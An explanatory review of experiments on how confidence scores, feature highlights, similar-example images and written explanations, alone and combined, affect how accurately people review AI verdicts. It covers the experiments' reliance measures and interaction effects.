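# How Combining Several Types of AI Explanation Affects Human Oversight

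## What reviewers are shown and what it means for explanations to add up

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the reviewer, checks what an AI system produces and can accept, correct or reject it. For example, a radiologist may look at a scan that software has already read, or an engineer may check an AI agent's work before it takes effect. Designers usually show reviewers some information alongside the AI's output, often several kinds at once, to help them judge whether the output is right. Information that helps when shown alone may help less, or even do harm, when shown with another kind.

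Suppose a newspaper fact-checker has to rule on the claim that a city's bus ridership doubled between 2019 and 2023. An AI system has given its verdict, or answer, that the claim is false. The fact-checker can accept the verdict or look further. Participants faced a similar choice in an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). They saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and they could click on boxes to open the evidence. Depending on their group, they also got an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty, or neither. They then chose between using the AI's answer and doing more research. When time ran out, the evidence and explanations disappeared and they had to decide.

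Each kind of information shown beside the verdict is an explanation type. "Explanation" is broader here than in everyday speech, since even a percentage on its own counts as one.

| Explanation type | What it gives the reviewer | On the bus claim |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | A number or band for how likely the verdict is to be right | "82% likely to be correct" |
| Feature highlight | Marks or weights on the parts of the input that most influenced the verdict | Shading on the word "doubled" |
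| Retrieved example | A similar past case, usually from the training data | An older claim that tram ridership had tripled, labelled false |
| Retrieved evidence | Passages from outside sources that bear on the verdict | Passenger totals from the transport authority's annual report |
| Written explanation | AI-generated prose that argues for the verdict | "Ridership rose by about 12%, so it did not double." |

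Research papers often use other names for the types in the table. For example, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) uses the terms "feature-based explanations" for highlights and "example-based explanations" for similar past cases. The origin of an aid also matters, because retrieved evidence comes from outside the model and can contradict it. The other types usually come from the model that gave the verdict, or from software that probes that model.

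### The interaction contrast

The effect of a single aid is reviewers' accuracy with the aid minus their accuracy without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls this difference "behavioral value". Testing two aids requires four groups of reviewers: one sees neither aid, one sees only the first, one sees only the second, and one sees both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers get 60% of cases right with neither aid, 66% with a confidence score and 64% with feature highlights. The score is worth 6 points and the highlights 4. If the effects add up, reviewers who have both should reach 60 + 6 + 4 = 70%. Suppose they reach only 65%. The interaction contrast measures the shortfall:

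both − first alone − second alone + neither = 65 − 66 − 64 + 60 = −5 points

A contrast of zero means that the effects add up. A negative contrast means the combination is sub-additive, and a positive one means it is super-additive. Highlights raise accuracy by 4 points for reviewers who have nothing else but lower it by 1 point for reviewers who already have the score, so the −5 is also the change in the highlights' effect when the score is present.

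A negative contrast does not prove that the two aids should not appear together, as other possible results for the same pair show.

| Accuracy with both aids | Contrast | Comparison with the single aids |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | −2 | Less than the sum, but still better than either aid alone |
| 66% | −4 | No better than the confidence score alone |
| 65% | −5 | Worse than the confidence score alone |

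If accuracy with both aids is 68%, a designer has a good reason to show both. At 66%, the highlights take up space and reading time without improving accuracy. At 65%, reviewers would do better without the highlights. All three results are sub-additive, so readers need to see the four accuracies along with the contrast. A positive contrast can also mislead. If each aid alone lowered accuracy from 60% to 55%, and the pair gave 54%, the contrast would be +4, but reviewers would still do best with neither aid. In a real experiment, whether a gap of a few points is meaningful also depends on the statistical test, the measurement scale and the sample size.

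### What average accuracy hides

A reviewer can over-rely on the AI by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. One of these errors can become more common while the other becomes less common, so the average error rate may not change.

Say an AI system labels 100 claims true or false and gets 70 right. With a plain screen, reviewers accept 60 of the 70 correct verdicts and reject 15 of the 30 wrong ones, making 75 correct decisions. With a fuller screen, they accept 68 of the 70 and reject 7 of the 30, which is also 75 correct decisions. But they now miss 23 of the AI's errors instead of 15. If their job is to catch errors, the fuller screen has made them much worse at it.

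Counting final decisions still leaves a gap. A reviewer who agrees with a correct verdict may have learned something from it, or may have thought the same all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for two decisions on every case: one unaided, and a final one after the AI's advice appears. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the person and the AI agree from the start, since nobody can tell from those whose judgement the person followed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts the same restriction. The remaining patterns yield two ratios:

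- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initially wrong answers that the reviewer corrects when the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of initially right answers that the reviewer keeps when the AI is wrong.

Higher scores are better on both measures. A reviewer who is initially wrong on 20 claims where the AI is right, and corrects 8 of them, has an RAIR of 40%. If the same reviewer is initially right on 10 claims where the AI is wrong, and keeps the right answer on 7, the RSR is 70%. Low RAIR indicates under-reliance and low RSR indicates over-reliance. A reviewer who always adopted the AI's answer would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR.

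Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 online participants who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The AI was a simple text classifier, and the reviews were chosen so that it was wrong on half of them. Highlighting the words that had influenced the classifier raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant result, while RSR barely changed (71.9% without highlights, 69.5% with them). Final accuracy was 53.9% in one group and 56.3% in the other, too small a difference to distinguish the groups. Reporting only final accuracy would have hidden the change in RAIR.

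Casolin and colleagues found a worse trade-off in a bird-identification experiment with 274 participants. People who saw only the AI's answer finished with 66.9% accuracy, and people who also saw highlights and similar images finished with 63.4%. The averages stayed close because a rise in RAIR from 41.1% to 50.4% partly offset a fall in RSR from 88.8% to 72.7%.

The two sets of figures are not fully comparable because Schemmer and colleagues define the ratios over all participants' cases together, while Casolin and colleagues average each participant's ratios. Pooling the cases gives people who start out wrong more often more weight in RAIR. For example, if one participant makes a single initial error and keeps it, and another makes two and corrects both, the pooled RAIR is two thirds, while the average of their individual RAIRs is one half.

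Both ratios also need that first unaided decision, which can't be collected if the screen shows the verdict from the start. Studies still differ in which measures they report. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR.

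### Why the effects might not add up

Several mechanisms could produce a negative contrast. Each is only a hypothesis for any particular pair of aids, but they predict somewhat different results, so experiments can at least partly tell them apart.

The aids may carry the same information. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) presented explanations as coloured highlights on a data table, as a bar chart or as full text, and all of them showed how much each item had counted towards the AI's suggestion. Someone who had read the highlights would learn little from the bar chart. If overlap is the only reason the gains don't add up, the pair should do about as well as the better aid alone, which is 66% in the invented example. Replacing one aid with something that carries new information, such as a passage from an outside source, should then restore some of the gain.

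Combined aids may also fall short of the sum of their separate effects because reviewers have too little room to improve. If reviewers already get 90% right and each of two aids adds 6 points, additivity predicts 102%. *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* contains an example of a ceiling effect that looked like an interaction. On the easier problems, the format seemed to matter differently to strong and weak pupils, but the strong pupils averaged 9.0 and 9.5 out of 10 in the two formats, so they had little room to score higher. With AI advice, the ceiling can be well below 100%. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic AI errors, which people may learn to spot, from random errors, which follow no pattern, and a better screen cannot help anyone detect a random error. If a ceiling causes the shortfall, the shortfall should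 shrink on cases where reviewers have more room to improve.

A more worrying possibility is that the aids seem to confirm one another. A high confidence score next to a fluent written explanation can look like agreement between two independent sources, even when both come from one model. If two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, both will be wrong in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% if they share all their errors. A reviewer who mistakes shared errors for independent ones will be far too confident. Even a single explanation can have some of this effect because, as Schemmer and colleagues note, people sometimes take it as a general sign of competence. This effect should raise RAIR and lower RSR. The bird figures show this pattern, though other mechanisms could also produce it.

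Adding explanations may also divide a reviewer's attention. Each new panel takes time to read and compare with the rest, and a reviewer who is short of time may skim them all. Casolin and colleagues discuss a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the consequences of being wrong, and accept the answer unchecked when the effort outweighs the consequences. Extra panels could add enough effort that reviewers stop checking. If so, the loss should grow under time pressure and shrink when the designer merges the panels. Divided attention, like false confirmation, could also make a pair of explanations perform worse than the better one alone, at 65% in the example. Overlap in content and a ceiling do not predict that by themselves.

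### Cognitive load and expertise

Psychologists who study teaching have worked on this problem since the 1980s under the name cognitive load theory. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its display place on a person's working memory and attention. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) explain in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* that working memory can hold only a little new information, and only briefly, but that these limits almost disappear for material a person already knows well. A fluent reader, for example, takes in a long word as one item, while a beginner has to work through its letters. Some of the load therefore comes from how complex the material is for that person (intrinsic load), and some from how it is presented (extraneous load). The designer of a review screen mostly controls the extraneous load.

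Two findings from this research apply to combined aids. The split-attention effect occurs when people have to combine sources that make no sense separately, such as a geometry diagram and a list of solution steps. Learners do better when the steps are placed inside the diagram. The redundancy effect occurs when each source is complete on its own. Chandler and Sweller gave learners a diagram of blood flow through the heart and lungs, with or without text describing the same flow. The diagram alone worked better because learners given the text spent effort on it but learned nothing new from it. A designer should therefore combine sources that can't be understood separately, but remove one if either would be enough alone.

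The evidence that cognitive load explains these effects is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves. Zhang (2024), a paper on the presentation size of instructional materials, cites a meta-analysis in which most studies that measured load could not confirm that splitting information across sources raises it. These experiments also tested what students learned, whereas reviewers judge one case after another. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) is closer to reviewers' work because it studied professionals who worked with AI. Extraneous load was associated with lower output quality about three times as strongly as intrinsic load was (coefficients of roughly −0.47 and −0.15). These are correlations, so they do not establish that cluttered presentation caused the poorer work.

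What counts as clutter depends on the reader. Support that helps novices can become less useful to people who know more, or even hold them back, which is called the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) attributes the effect to the work of reconciling outside guidance with knowledge the expert already has. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (Kalyuga, 2018) describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Line-by-line notes in modern English helped novices, but highly skilled readers did better with the bare text because they could not help checking the notes against their own interpretations. The reversal is in which format suits each group, and it is often only partial. The experts in the experiment did not become worse than the novices.

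Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 such studies in a 2025 meta-analysis. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by about half a standard deviation (0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less, by 0.428 standard deviations. Individual results conflict, though. The literature review in *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* includes a study in which worked examples particularly helped students who already knew more.

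The same pair of aids on a review screen may therefore have different contrasts for different people. A beginner may learn from similar bird images what to look for, while an ornithologist may only lose time checking them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, also concludes that AI explanations can improve performance under certain conditions, particularly for novices. However, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on lay participants or crowd workers, so a contrast from this literature may differ in size, or even in sign, for specialists.

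## Confidence scores combined with highlighted text or feature weights

A reviewer can use a confidence score to decide which verdicts to check, and feature highlights to check them. Together, the two aids might therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, tested all four conditions needed to measure this interaction: neither aid, each aid alone, and both together.

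### Judging film genres

Qu and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants read plot summaries of films that an AI system had assigned to two or three genres, such as comedy and romance. For each film, they answered yes or no when asked if it belonged to all of those genres, so one wrong genre made the AI's classification wrong.

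Every participant judged 40 films, ten in each condition. In each set of ten, five of the system's verdicts were right and five were wrong. Participants knew the system made mistakes, but not how many. Four people judged each batch of 40 films, and the order of the conditions rotated among them. Each set of ten films therefore appeared once in every condition, and practice or tiredness could not favour one condition over another.

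Participants always saw the verdict. Depending on the condition, they also saw a coloured bar with a confidence score for each genre, highlighted sentences, both, or neither. The highlights appeared when participants clicked on a genre, with the strongest colour on the sentences that counted most towards it. Both aids came from the same simple classifiers, one per genre, which used only the words in a summary and not their order.

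| Condition | Accuracy | Verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Workload (1–7) | Seconds per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 57.7% | 73.3% | 65.6% | 3.66 | 43.4 |
| Confidence bars | 57.7% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 3.36 | 45.5 |
| Highlighted sentences | 60.4% | 69.7% | 59.4% | 3.22 | 45.2 |
| Both | 62.2% | 71.0% | 58.9% | 3.25 | 45.0 |

The figures for wrong verdicts are calculated from two published rates: how often participants accepted verdicts overall and how often they accepted correct ones.

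Confidence bars made no difference to accuracy for people without highlights, which stayed at 57.7%, but raised it from 60.4% to 62.2% for people with them. The combination was therefore super-additive. Together, the bars and highlights raised accuracy by 4.5 points, which is 1.8 points more than the sum of their separate gains (0 for bars and 2.7 for highlights).

Qu and colleagues compared the conditions in pairs and did not test the interaction. Participants with both aids were significantly more accurate than those with neither, while highlights alone brought no significant improvement. This pattern can arise without an interaction if two modest effects add up and only their sum is large enough to detect. Accuracy in each condition is based on 2,000 decisions. If those decisions are treated as independent, the estimated interaction has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points,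 so the data are compatible with an interaction anywhere from roughly −2.5 to +6 points. Comparing each participant's own scores across the four conditions could narrow that range.

The contrast also varies by genre, which is another reason for caution. Among the four genres that participants found hardest, it is positive for war films (+3.1) and mysteries (+2.3) but negative for fantasy (−2.8) and period pieces (−2.7). Accuracy improved most for period pieces, from 38.1% with neither aid to 51.9% with both, but the contrast is still negative because highlights alone had already raised accuracy to 51.1%.

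The size of the contrast also depends on the scale. Qu and colleagues calculated a normalised accuracy, in which the worst of the four people who judged the same ten films scores 0% and the best scores 100%. On this measure the contrast is +12.8 points. Normalising corrects for sets of films that were hard for everyone, but it exaggerates small differences. If three people get six films right and the fourth gets seven, the three score 0% and the fourth scores 100%.

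### Where the improvement came from

Participants accepted 70–74% of the AI's verdicts when only half were right, so their main problem was over-reliance. Highlights reduced the share of wrong verdicts they accepted from 65.6% to 59.4%, probably by making some of the AI's mistakes easy to see. For example, the system labelled one film as crime largely because of a sentence about an insurance agent, and a reader can see at once that this is not the kind of agent that suggests a crime film.

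Participants accepted 59.4% of wrong verdicts with highlights alone and 58.9% with both highlights and confidence bars. Acceptance of correct verdicts rose from 80.0% to 83.1% with the bars, though the conditions did not differ significantly on this measure. The highlights may therefore have helped people notice errors, while the bars may have reassured them about correct verdicts.

The confidence scores also changed how people used the highlights. Participants kept highlighting on for about 61% of the time in both conditions that offered it, but when they could also see the scores, they spread that time less evenly across the genres, a significant difference. They seem to have used the scores to choose which genres to inspect.

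Confidence bars alone may have failed because participants had to combine several scores. If three genres each score 80% and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though the three bars look reassuring.

The combination was super-additive for accuracy but sub-additive for perceived workload. The bars alone lowered workload by 0.30 points on the seven-point scale and the highlights alone by 0.44, but the two together lowered it by only 0.41. Ratings of the system's understandability were also sub-additive, with a contrast of −0.92. Time per film did not differ significantly between conditions.

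People did take longer with the aids in a follow-up study that used harder texts. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023), 30 people with graduate-level training in technical fields judged whether medical articles belonged to a predicted topic. With both aids, they were right 63% of the time and took 120 seconds per article, compared with 60% and 105 seconds with neither. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but their confidence in their own decisions rose from 3.70 to 5.17 out of 7. The experiment had no condition with a single aid, so it can't show whether the combination works better than either aid alone, but the interviews afterwards help to explain how people combine the two.

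Seven participants said that the confidence score influenced whether they used the highlights. Two of them avoided the highlights when the score was low, reasoning that an uncertain system was not worth consulting. A designer would want the opposite, since doubtful verdicts need the most checking. Some participants read a score near 50% as "somewhat confident", when it meant that the classifier rated both verdicts about equally likely. Others accepted wrong verdicts because they saw a high score together with relevant keywords in the highlighted sentences. Both signals came from the same classifier, which had not accounted for the context of those words, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the verdict was right.

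### Predicting income in four steps

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, tested a similar combination with numbers in place of text. Participants saw a person's age, occupation, education and five other attributes, and predicted whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The profiles came from 1994 US census data, with the income threshold raised for inflation. The AI, a decision-tree model, was right on 75% of the selected cases.

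Each group saw everything that the previous group saw, plus something more:

1. The verdict alone.
2. The probability that the model assigned to its verdict.
3. The model's recall for each income class, meaning the share of people in that class whom it classifies correctly.
4. Feature weights, showing how much each attribute counted for this person and on average.

Papantonis and Belle report 120 participants in their abstract but 112 in their methods section and conclusion. The results fit 112, or four groups of 28. In the group with feature weights, 64.3% answered one of the test questions correctly, which is 18 of 28 people and would be impossible in a group of 30. They do not explain the discrepancy, but the 120 may include people they excluded for failing attention checks.

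An earlier version of the study with the same title, *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), lists the accuracies. The gains in the last column were calculated before rounding.

| What participants saw | Accuracy before help | Accuracy after help | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 70.5% | 77.9% | 7.4 |
| Plus probability | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.5 |
| Plus recall | 77.6% | 79.9% | 2.2 |
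| Plus feature weights | 76.7% | 78.3% | 1.6 |

Papantonis and Belle conclude that confidence information was enough to raise accuracy, since participants significantly outperformed the model's 75% in every group except the one that saw only the verdict. The evidence is weak because the groups hardly differ. The 95% confidence interval was 74.7–80.8% with the verdict alone and 75.0–82.3% with the probability added, so 75% falls just inside the first interval and just outside the second. After receiving help, the two groups were only 0.6 points apart.

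The verdict-only group also improved the most, partly because it started lowest. Participants gained most when they were unsure and the model was confident, whether or not they saw its confidence. In those cases, accuracy rose by 22.3 points with the verdict alone and by 10.7 points with the verdict and its probability. Adding recall and feature weights brought no clear improvement for people who already had the verdict and its probability.

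Feature weights may have done harm. When both the participant and the model were confident, accuracy in the group with feature weights fell significantly after help, by 5.4 points. Papantonis and Belle suggest that the explanations encouraged over-reliance or gave participants too much information to keep track of. The group with recall but no feature weights had the same average decline, though it was not significant, so the weights may not be the cause.

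### Confidence changed what people relied on

The extra information had clearer effects on reliance, which participants rated after each case. Those who saw the probability without recall or feature weights reported relying on the model about 19% more when it was confident than when it was not. In the other three groups, reliance hardly changed with the model's confidence. This is unsurprising for the first group, which could not see the probability. The other two could see it, but seem to have given it less weight when they had other information to consider.

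Papantonis and Belle regard this as a benefit of adding recall, because a high probability means less when the model often fails on the class in question. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, those shown recall switched to a verdict of "less than $100,000" in 89% of cases, compared with 41% for "more than $100,000". Without recall, the figures were 60% and 57%.

Low recall, however, means that the model misses many high earners, but its predictions that someone is a high earner can still be mostly right. Suppose that 100 people in a sample earn more than $100,000, and the model identifies 50 of them and wrongly includes 5 others. Its recall is only 50%, but 50 of its 55 "more than $100,000" predictions are right. Participants who distrusted those predictions may therefore have been mistaken.

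### Understanding the model without catching its errors

The feature weights had their strongest effect on a nine-question multiple-choice test about the model, which participants took at the end. The table compares the group that saw feature weights with the group that saw only verdicts.

| What the questions tested | Number of questions | Difference in average number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which attributes matter most and least overall | 2 | +0.96 |
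| Which attribute mattered most for one person | 1 | +0.64 |
| Which change to a profile would alter the verdict | 2 | +0.89 |
| What the model would predict for a new person | 2 | +0.50 |
| Whether a given verdict was correct | 2 | −0.04 |

The feature-weights group answered about three more questions correctly overall. Some of those answers required more than memory, because the weights did not directly show what would happen if an attribute changed. Seeing only the probability, or the probability and recall, did not significantly improve scores on any part of the test.

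The last row matters most for oversight. Participants who could describe how the model worked were no better at recognising when it was wrong about individual cases. Knowing that marital status counted heavily towards a verdict does not show whether a particular person earns more than $100,000. This understanding may still help an auditor looking for unfair or fragile rules in a model, or a reviewer who has to justify a decision.

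Part of the difference in understanding may come from training. Only the feature-weights group received an introduction to the explanations, and its members had to answer at least two of three comprehension questions correctly to take part. But training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Nobody in the other three groups correctly named the attribute that had mattered most for the person in the question. If those 84 people had guessed at random among the eight options, about ten would have been right, so many of them probably shared the same wrong idea of how the model worked.

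People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those who saw only the verdict did not rate their understanding significantly lower than those who saw feature weights. The two groups with confidence information but no weights did rate theirs lower than the feature-weights group, perhaps because the confidence scores reminded them that the model could be wrong. A dashboard designer who asks reviewers whether they understand the AI may therefore get a misleading answer.

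### What the cumulative design leaves out

Nobody in the income experiment saw feature weights without confidence information, so the interaction contrast has a missing term. If probability and recall count as one aid and feature weights as the other, and *x* is the unknown accuracy with feature weights alone, the contrast is:

78.3 − 79.9 − *x* + 77.9 = 76.3 − *x*

The experiment did not test feature weights alone, so it cannot show whether the aids are sub-additive or super-additive. The contrast would be −3.7 (sub-additive) if feature weights alone had given 80%, and +2.3 (super-additive) if they had given 74%.

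The results for understanding have the same gap. Feature weights without confidence information might have raised understanding just as much, or more. So although the last group had both good accuracy and good understanding, this does not establish that confidence and explanations are complementary, as Papantonis and Belle describe them. A cumulative design shows what each addition does for people who already have the earlier aids, which is useful when adding a panel to an existing screen, but it does not show whether the new panel's effect depends on those aids.

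### Why highlights helped in one experiment and not in others

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had already asked whether explanations add anything once people can see the AI's confidence, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* About 100 online participants in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI, a language model, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to the accuracy of people working without it. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short arguments written by a person for the logic questions.

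On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's verdict and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either they or the AI did alone. This is known as complementary performance. Adding highlights gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than those generated by software, so poor explanation quality is probably not the only reason explanations didn't help.

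*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) used an earlier version of the income task. Showing confidence scores led participants to follow the AI more often when its confidence was high, but did not make their final answers more accurate. The cases where the AI's confidence was low were also hard for people, who had no better answer to give. Feature weights changed neither reliance nor accuracy, although only nine people saw them.

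| Experiment | Verdict only | With confidence | With highlights or weights | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, films | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Papantonis and Belle, income | 77.9% | 79.9% | Not tested | 78.3% |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | Not tested | 89% | Not tested | 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues, income | Tested with 9 people | Tested with 9 people | Tested with 9 people | Not tested |

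Only the film experiment has an entry in every column, but the first three experiments can all be used to compare confidence scores alone with confidence scores plus highlights or feature weights. When these were added, accuracy rose by 4.5 points in the film experiment and fell by about 1 to 2 points in the others, but only the rise was statistically significant.

All three figures measure the accuracy of final decisions, so the choice of outcome measure does not explain this difference. Papantonis and Belle recommend combining the aids because explanations improved understanding, which Bansal and colleagues did not measure. This makes the two studies' published conclusions sound further apart than their accuracy results, which largely agree.

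The AI's accuracy probably explains part of the difference. Highlights in the film experiment mainly helped people reject wrong verdicts, and half of the verdicts were wrong. If participants had accepted right verdicts and wrong verdicts as often as they did in that experiment, but the AI had been right 84% of the time, as it was on the beer reviews, adding highlights to the confidence bars would have raised participants' accuracy by about 2.2 points instead of 4.5. Highlights alone would have raised it by only 0.2 points. This is only an illustration, because people would also behave differently with a better AI. But it shows that a benefit found in an experiment with many errors can almost disappear when errors are rare, even if reviewers are just as good at spotting each one.

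But the AI's accuracy can't fully account for these results. The AI answered 65% of the logic questions correctly, which left plenty of errors to catch, yet explanations still did not help. On the logic questions and the beer reviews, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. In the film experiment, by contrast, highlights made people more likely to reject a wrong verdict.

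The tasks differ in how easily a reader can check an explanation, which may be why their results differ. Film summaries had up to 40 sentences, so highlights saved people some searching, and a word the AI had misread, such as "agent", was obvious once they found it. The arguments for wrong answers to the logic questions were written to sound plausible. Participants could check little in the income task because they could not tell how much weight marital status deserved. The book review results also fit this hypothesis. Highlights in that task improved accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong, and unaided people would not have made most of the AI's mistakes. The hypothesis is untested because no experiment here changed only how easy the explanations were to check.

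More recent experiments have mostly had similar results to Bansal and colleagues'. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance, mostly on wrong verdicts, and left overall accuracy about the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they then saw an explanation, even though the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. The test statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

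*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, had results closer to those of the film study. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but its influence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Like the highlighted film summaries, they pointed people to something they could check for themselves.

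## Feature highlights combined with retrieved examples in bird identification

Retrieved examples of similar past cases should also be easy to check, because anyone can compare two bird photographs without knowing how a model works. Casolin and colleagues tested such examples together with feature highlights, using a separate group of people for each of the four conditions needed to measure an interaction between the two.

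The 274 participants were 133 psychology students, 95 Mechanical Turk workers and 46 people recruited in person at a university. Each named the species in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of every species to help. They answered before and after seeing the AI's answer and any explanation. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 birds (58%), about as often as people in the pilot studies. Participants knew only that it performed like an average person.

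### Where the similar images and highlights came from

The similar images came from ExMatchina, a method that Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues introduced in *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020). An image classifier turns a photograph into lists of numbers that record which visual patterns it contains. ExMatchina takes the list from the network's last convolutional layer, the final stage that scans for such patterns, and compares it with the list for every training image. The measure is cosine similarity:

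similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Lists in the same proportions, such as (3, 1) and (6, 2), have a similarity of 1, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a similarity of 0.6. Participants saw the two training images with the highest similarity, known as the nearest neighbours, without their species names.

The retrieved images are similar by the network's measure, and a birdwatcher might choose others. If the network confuses two species, the retrieved images may well show the wrong one. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) also found that the choice of network layer could greatly change the accuracy of predictions based on nearest neighbours.

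The highlights came from SHAP, which uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the model's score, averaged over every order in which the parts could appear. Suppose a network scores a species at 10 with a bird's beak and wing hidden, 40 with only the beak visible, 20 with only the wing visible, and 70 with both (these numbers are invented). The beak adds 30 points if it appears first and 50 if it appears second, so its value is 40. The wing adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. Together they account for the whole rise of 60 points. In the bird experiment the parts were single pixels. There were far too many to calculate their values exactly, so the software estimated them from the network's response to small changes.

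For the combined display, Casolin and colleagues applied SHAP to the two neighbours. They argue that the three displays carried roughly the same information, because SHAP picked out similar features on the original bird and its neighbours. But people given only highlights saw which parts of the original bird had mattered, whereas the description of the combined display mentions highlights only on the neighbours. The combined display was therefore not simply the other two side by side, and any interaction in the results could come from moving the highlights to different images.

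### Two harms that roughly add up

The table includes the two reliance ratios. RAIR measures how often people correct an initial error when the AI is right, and RSR measures how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. The last row shows what the combined group would have scored if the separate effects had been additive.

| Explanation | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after AI | RAIR | RSR |
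|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Neighbours | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Combined | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |
| Combined, if effects added up | – | 64.0% | 41.0% | 74.2% |

Highlights alone lowered RSR by 5.1 points, and neighbours alone lowered it by 9.5. If these effects simply added together, the combined group's RSR would be 74.2%. Its actual RSR was 72.7%, the lowest of any group, but the interaction contrast is only −1.5 points, which is weak evidence that the two aids interfered with each other.

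The contrast for RAIR is larger, at +9.4 points. Highlights alone lowered RAIR by 8.0 points and neighbours alone raised it by 7.9, so the two would have roughly cancelled out if their effects simply added, but the combined group scored about the same as the group with neighbours alone. Highlights may do less harm when they appear on the neighbours, or their apparent harm may have been due to chance.

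Casolin and colleagues did not test these contrasts. If the four groups were about equal in size, the published standard deviations imply 95% ranges of roughly −15 to +12 points for RSR and −6 to +25 for RAIR. Both ranges include zero, but they also include interactions large enough to matter in practice. The ratios are noisy partly because each is based on few decisions. The AI was wrong on five birds, so each participant's RSR depended on at most five answers, and participants with no qualifying cases received a default score of 50%.

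The clearest differences appeared when Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw neighbours. On average, their RAIR was a significant 16.6 points higher than with highlights alone, and their RSR was a significant 12.8 points lower than with no explanation. The combined display did not differ significantly from neighbours alone on either ratio, and the fall in RAIR with highlights alone was not significant. Casolin and colleagues conclude that the combination is no better or worse for reliance than its components, but the ranges are wide enough that the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

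The neighbours mainly affected participants who were already good at the task. Among those whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's, participants who saw neighbours had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR than those who saw only highlights, though the evidence was weak. The less accurate participants showed no such difference and improved in all four groups, largely because the AI was more accurate than they were. The more accurate participants improved detectably only without explanations, and the evidence for this was also weak.

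Accuracy rose more on clear photographs than on ones where blur, poor light or an awkward angle hid the bird. On the difficult photographs, the more accurate participants tended to get worse with every type of explanation and better without one, but these differences were not significant. Their RAIR and RSR were still higher on difficult photographs than on clear ones, which is possible because a change in accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong.

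### Predicting the AI's answer without judging it better

In the second part of the experiment, participants saw an explanation but not the AI's answer, and had to guess what that answer was. Colin, Fel and colleagues developed this kind of test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) to measure how well an explanation helps people understand a model. Participants saw four new birds, two that the AI had identified correctly and two that it had got wrong. In each pair, one bird had two neighbours from the species the AI had named, and the other had only one.

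When the AI was wrong and both neighbours matched its answer, people who saw neighbours, with or without highlights, guessed the answer correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only highlights. When the AI was right but one neighbour came from another species, they guessed correctly 29.1 points less often than the highlights-only group. Each result comes from a single photograph, so something unusual about that bird may explain part of the difference.

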